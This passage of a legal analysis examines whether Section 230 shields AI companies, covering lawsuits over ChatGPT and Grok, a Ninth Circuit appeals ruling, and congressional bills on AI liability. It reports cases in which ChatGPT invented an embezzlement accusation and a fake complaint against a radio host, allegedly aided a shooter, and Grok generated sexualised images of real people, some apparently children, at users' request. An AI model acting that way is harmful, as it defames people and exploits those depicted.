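Law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI "is the publisher of ChatGPT output". His conclusion is probably right, but being a publisher does not by itself rule out immunity. Section 230 protects publishers when the information comes from someone else, and OpenAI probably lacks that protection because nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies.

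Other cases against OpenAI have moved forward on different questions. In April 2026 Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, declined to dismiss or pause a suit that alleges ChatGPT contributed to two deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the dispute was over whether similar cases in state court would resolve all the claims.

A widow has also sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she opposed a First Amendment defence. Neither summary mentions Section 230, though OpenAI's filings may refer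 to it in passing.

### Defamation suits

Defamation claims should provide the clearest test of Section 230, because the plaintiff cannot recast them as claims about design. But OpenAI fought the best-known defamation case on other grounds. A ChatGPT user had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit, and ChatGPT wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters was not involved in the lawsuit. When the user asked for the full complaint, ChatGPT produced a fabricated one.

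*Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reports that OpenAI sought dismissal by arguing that the user knew the accusation was false and that the terms of use warned that ChatGPT makes things up. The article lists no argument based on Section 230. The Georgia court let the case continue in January 2024, then ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. A company that can win under defamation law has little reason to risk an unfavourable precedent on Section 230.

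The solar company Wolf River Electric and the activist Robby Starbuck have sued Google over false statements by its AI products. Wolf River's case concerns an AI summary in Google's search results, so it resembles the older decisions that protected search snippets more closely than Walters's case does. Google's position would depend on whether the accusation against Wolf River appeared on any web page before it appeared in the summary.

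### Who made Grok's images

The suits over Grok, xAI's chatbot, raise the question of authorship more directly. In late December 2025, users of X began tagging Grok under other people's photographs and telling it to undress the people in them. Grok edited the pictures and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex*).

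St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She argues that Section 230 should not apply because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation" (as quoted in The Verge, 2026). She also alleges that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed, which lets her argue that her claim does not treat xAI as a publisher. A class action complaint filed in California the same month, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), likewise describes the deepfakes at issue as "created by Grok". Three Tennessee teenagers then filed a suit that *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies as a possible test of Section 230.

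xAI's known responses have mostly concerned where and how the cases should proceed. It countersued St. Clair, arguing that X's terms of service required her to sue in Texas. In a proposed class action in San José, the company asked to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The judge is Pitts, who decided *Forrest*. He refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. These rulings leave Section 230 untouched.

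If xAI does invoke the statute, its best argument will be that users supplied the photographs and asked for exactly the unlawful change. That puts xAI in a better position than a company whose model invents a libel in reply to an innocent question. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI has already sued a user over child sexual abuse material. But a user's responsibility does not rule out xAI's. The users supplied harmless photographs and an instruction, and Grok made the images sexual. *Bouck* also weakens xAI's argument, because Seeborg was willing to treat text as Meta's creation even though scammers had asked for ads of that kind.

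### Free speech and the Minnesota suit

An AI company that relies on Section 230 wants its model's output to be treated as someone else's information, but if it also relies on the First Amendment, it may want to describe the output as its own expression. The two positions can be consistent, because the First Amendment also protects people who distribute other people's speech and people who want to read it. But a company that emphasises the editorial choices it made in training a model supplies evidence that it helped to create what the model writes.

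xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law shows a way around this. The law bans "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, and allows penalties of $500,000 for each unlawful use. MPR News (2026) reports that xAI's complaint relies on the First Amendment rights of Grok's users. The company also warned that a service whose users made 100,000 banned images could owe $50 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). In this account the users make the images and Grok is their instrument, which is also what xAI would need to say under Section 230.

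The Minnesota law leaves Section 230 intact, so xAI could still raise it as a defense if sued under the new law. A court might accept that users have a free-speech interest in making images with Grok and still find that xAI helped create them. The user's part in making an image would not rule out xAI's, just as a ghostwriter and a client can both be responsible for a libel.

xAI sued to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban on 27 July 2026, five days before the law was due to take effect. On 31 July, a federal judge refused to block it. In September, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced a second refusal in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court has nevertheless put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

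### When a company can appeal

On 10 August 2026, in the litigation over Facebook and Instagram, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit. Meta had appealed after the trial judge refused to dismiss several claims. Under the ruling, an AI company that loses an early Section 230 argument must normally wait for a final judgment to appeal, rather than seek review before the expense of collecting evidence and going to trial.

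An appeal after trial comes too late to protect a right not to stand trial, which the law gives some government officials, but it can still protect a defence to liability because the appeals court can overturn the judgment. Meta pointed to the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought", but Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read them as part of a provision that overrides inconsistent state laws. She wrote that Congress knows how to grant immunity from suit expressly and had not done so here. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

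Nguyen also found that the issue was too closely tied to the facts for a separate appeal, because a court must examine whether each claim treats the company as a publisher of third-party content. This is especially true of AI, where a court may need to know what the user typed, which sources the model used and what it added before it can tell who provided the unlawful part.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the result "absurd" and contrary to the statute's text and goals. Its concern about cost is reasonable, because a defence that succeeds only after a trial protects a small company much less than one that ends the case in the first few months. Still, judges can dismiss weak cases early under the ruling, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*, and a trial judge can permit an immediate appeal. Meta had requested such an appeal over an earlier ruling in the same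 litigation, and the judge had refused.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide how far Section 230 protects Meta's design choices, as The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) emphasises, and it did not address generative AI. But its rule on appeals covers the federal courts in California, where plaintiffs have brought many of the suits against Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A company that fails to get a claim dismissed under Section 230 there will usually have to defend it through trial or settle before any appeals court considers who created the output. *Raine* is in state court, where California's own rules on appeals apply.

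## Bills in Congress to exclude AI from Section 230

As of December 2026, Congress has not excluded AI from Section 230. The oldest and most direct attempt is the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, *S. 1993* (2023), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 14 June 2023. It would have added an item to subsection (e), which lists the laws that Section 230 does not affect. Section 230 could then no longer limit a federal or state civil claim or criminal charge against the provider of an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service".

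The bill defined generative AI as an AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. It kept Section 230(c)(2)(A), which protects the good-faith removal of objectionable material.

On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023), he pointed out that no committee had considered the bill and warned that heavy-handed regulation could stifle innovation. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad but said he would rather reform it. Hawley replied that he only wanted to "open up the courtroom doors" to parents.

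The bill expired when that Congress ended. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists its last action as the referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The episode is little evidence of how much support an exclusion would have, because senators never voted on the bill and Cruz objected partly on procedural grounds.

### A libel that the AI only spellchecked

Suppose the town forum adds a writing aid, built on a language model, to its comment box. A user falsely writes that the baker "went to prisson for fraud", the aid corrects the spelling, and the user posts the sentence. Today the forum has a strong defence, because the user supplied the accusation and, under *Roommates.com*, correcting a message's spelling does not forfeit Section 230 protection.

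Under the 2023 bill, the forum would probably lose that defence. The bill defines generative AI by what a system can do, so a language model that could write a whole post counts even if it only removed one letter. The forum also provided the aid. Its best remaining argument is that the "conduct underlying the claim" is publishing a libel, which it would have published with or without the typo. But "involves" is imprecise, and the bill does not require the AI to have contributed to what made the post unlawful. The baker could argue that the aid was involved, and that might be enough for her case to proceed.

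Ten organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF, raised this problem in a letter to Senate leaders two days before Hawley's attempt. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank that also signed the letter, published it. They thought the definition could cover autocorrect, predictive text and perhaps grammar checkers. They also gave the example of a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has an AI tool sing them. The tool's provider would lose its protection even though the musician wrote every word.

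The letter goes too far when it suggests that a platform could become liable for all its users' posts just because it offers such a tool. If a second user types the accusation without the writing aid, it is hard to see how publishing that post "involves" the aid. The forum's position is worse if it uses a language model to screen every post for abuse, since AI then helps decide whether to publish each one. A forum that screened nothing would keep its protection. This would give forums a reason not to screen posts, which is close to the incentive that Section 230 was meant to remove after the Prodigy ruling.

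The forum would also keep its immunity if the user had corrected the sentence in ChatGPT and pasted it in, because the bill covers only AI that the service itself uses or provides. But as the letter points out, a platform cannot reliably tell whether a user copied a post from the platform's own AI tool or from another one.

A narrower bill could remove protection only where the AI's contribution helped make the content unlawful. It would keep protection for a spelling aid but not for a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction. This standard would closely resemble the material contribution test that courts already apply, so the bill would mainly confirm that the test applies to AI.

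### New rights to sue

Hawley introduced his next bill on the subject, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), with Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, on 29 September 2025. It would instead treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring cases.

A claimant could win by proving any one of these, along with the harm it caused:

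- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. In this case the developer is liable even if it took every possible care.

"Harm" includes physical injury, injury to reputation and emotional distress, and "design" includes the choice of training data and the fine-tuning of the model. The act would apply to harm from before it became law, as long as the claimant sued afterwards.

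The AI LEAD Act never mentions Section 230, so it does not expressly exclude AI from it. This gap is significant because a federal right to sue does not automatically override Section 230. *Roommates.com* was a suit under federal housing law, and the Ninth Circuit still applied Section 230 to part of it. A developer sued under the Act could therefore raise the defence, although a judge might decide that Congress had implicitly ruled it out for these claims. The defence would matter most for claims about what a model wrote, such as a claim by the baker for reputational injury from a false answer.

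PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If such a law left Section 230 unchanged, developers could still try to use it as a defense. The same month, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Nextgov). Section 230 should rarely matter under that bill, because a claim that an agent broke into a computer does not treat its developer as a publisher.

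### Repeal for everyone

The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal all of Section 230. Republican Senator Lindsey Graham introduced it on 17 December 2025 with nine other senators, including Durbin, Hawley and Blumenthal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, the repeal would take effect two years after the bill became law.

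Repeal would end the Section 230 argument over who creates a model's answer, because nobody would have the section's protection. The town forum would lose its protection for every comment, whether or not AI was involved, along with the separate protection for removing posts in good faith. Experts warn that platforms might respond by censoring too much or by giving up moderation altogether (The Washington Times, 2026). Repeal is a very large change if the aim is only to settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots, though the sponsors mainly want to let people sue social media companies.

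The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Quiver Quantitative's tracking page, *Sunset Section 230 Act*, showed only the bill's introduction and referral to the Commerce Committee.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who also sponsored the repeal bill, released a discussion draft of her Trump America AI Act, nearly 300 pages long, on 18 March 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would repeal Section 230 after two years, allow claims against AI developers much like those in the AI LEAD Act, and impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when the firm wrote, two days after the draft's release.

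### Other federal frameworks in 2026

In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House instead urged Congress to avoid "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird found that Blackburn's draft generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed on developers' liability and on repealing Section 230.

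Several proposals would instead limit state law. If Congress displaced the state law behind a claim, an AI company would not need Section 230 to defend against it. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). How much such a provision affects lawsuits depends on whether it reaches ordinary tort law or only statutes written for AI. A clause in Blackburn's draft preserves generally applicable law, including the common law on which most injury claims rest.

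In September, Cruz was negotiating a Senate bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who had sponsored legislation to repeal Section 230. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text. The duty seems aimed at dangers such as biological and nuclear threats, so it would probably not cover libel or harmful conversations.

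Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing legislation that covers company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Whether an exclusion is a good idea

In November 2023, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued to the Senate for excluding AI from Section 230. In *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), he said that Section 230, on its most sensible reading, already treats generative AI as a content creator, but that the ambiguity might persist unless Congress acted. He warned that if courts chose the other reading, injured people could lose their remedies under state law, and the largest AI developers would gain "sweeping immunity". He also wanted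 liability to encourage companies to make their products safer.

Opponents reply that Congress does not need to exclude AI output if the statute already does, as Cox, Wyden and Perault believe. But companies can still plead the defence, and plaintiffs have to spend time and money answering it. Collin Walke, the data-privacy lawyer, told Nolan that Hawley proposed his bill because courts have tended to extend Section 230 as far as possible. That fear was reasonable in 2023 but is less pressing after *Bouck*, although a single trial judge's ruling does not provide the certainty Arnold wanted.

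The 2023 bill would have made it clear that Section 230 does not apply when a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime. For ordinary websites, it would have replaced the question of who created the unlawful part of the content with the question of whether AI was involved, which is also uncertain. The bill's wording therefore matters even to people who agree that chatbots should have no immunity.

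The argument that an exclusion would encourage companies to take care depends on the law under which the plaintiff sues, because the exclusion itself removes the defence from careful and careless companies alike. Negligence law does reward care, since a company that took reasonable precautions should win. Louis Shaheen proposes making Section 230 protection depend on steps to prevent harm, which would reward care within Section 230 itself, but courts would have to decide which steps were enough.

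The cost of litigation is a stronger objection. Section 230 lets services end weak cases early, and the coalition warned in its letter that plaintiffs could avoid early dismissal by plausibly alleging that generative AI was "somehow involved". Big companies can afford to defend such cases, but a small developer may have to settle even when it has done nothing wrong. Courts have already reduced the benefit of Section 230. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* got past it with allegations about Meta's AI, and the Ninth Circuit has since limited early appeals. But those plaintiffs had to allege that the AI contributed to the fraud, and under the 2023 bill they would have had to allege much less.

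Arnold shares part of this concern. He noted that victims may first sue the small businesses that use a model because they are closest to the harm, even though the developer has more power to prevent it. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by letting a business that only deploys a system leave the case if the developer is in court and can pay. The bill does not exempt small developers.

The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* raised a broader objection, warning that the 2023 bill "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". The industry has since grown enormously without any firm assurance of immunity, which makes the prediction look exaggerated. However, this growth does not directly test the prediction, because companies have been working under an uncertain rule rather than an explicit exclusion.

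Opponents also worry about the laws states could enforce if the Hawley–Blumenthal bill passed. The coalition letter cites a 2023 Texas bill that would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs. Section 230 would have stopped Texas from enforcing it against websites for their users' posts, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could have allowed enforcement where a website's AI was involved. Websites would still have had a free speech defence, but the risk is a good reason not to lift the protection from state criminal law merely to help people sue chatbot companies.

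Congress could instead declare that AI companies are not liable for content that users direct their models to generate, an option mentioned in the American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*. This would encourage development, but the think tank accepts that it could also allow harmful content to spread. Such a law might well protect xAI over the sexualised images that users asked Grok to make. The Forum prefers laws against specific harms, such as deepfakes, while courts settle the general question. The DEFIANCE Act, which targets sexually explicit deepfakes, passed the Senate in January 2026 and was then awaiting action in the House, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley, New Mexico Attorney General Demand Action To Protect Children Online*. Laws this narrow avoid covering tools such as spelling aids, but they don't help people whom a chatbot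 libels in text.

### What a plaintiff would still have to prove

An exclusion would remove a defence without making anybody liable. If Congress had passed the 2023 bill, a person suing a chatbot's company for defamation would not have to argue over Section 230, but would still have to prove that the statement was false, that the company communicated it to someone else, and that the company was sufficiently at fault. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, so an exclusion would not have helped him.

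The 2023 bill would also have left the First Amendment and other federal statutes in place, including the securities law that later ended *Bouck*. The AI LEAD Act is much more generous to plaintiffs, but it would still require anyone alleging a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A family suing over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager who died by suicide would therefore usually need to prove that the chatbot could have been built more safely and that the defect caused the death.
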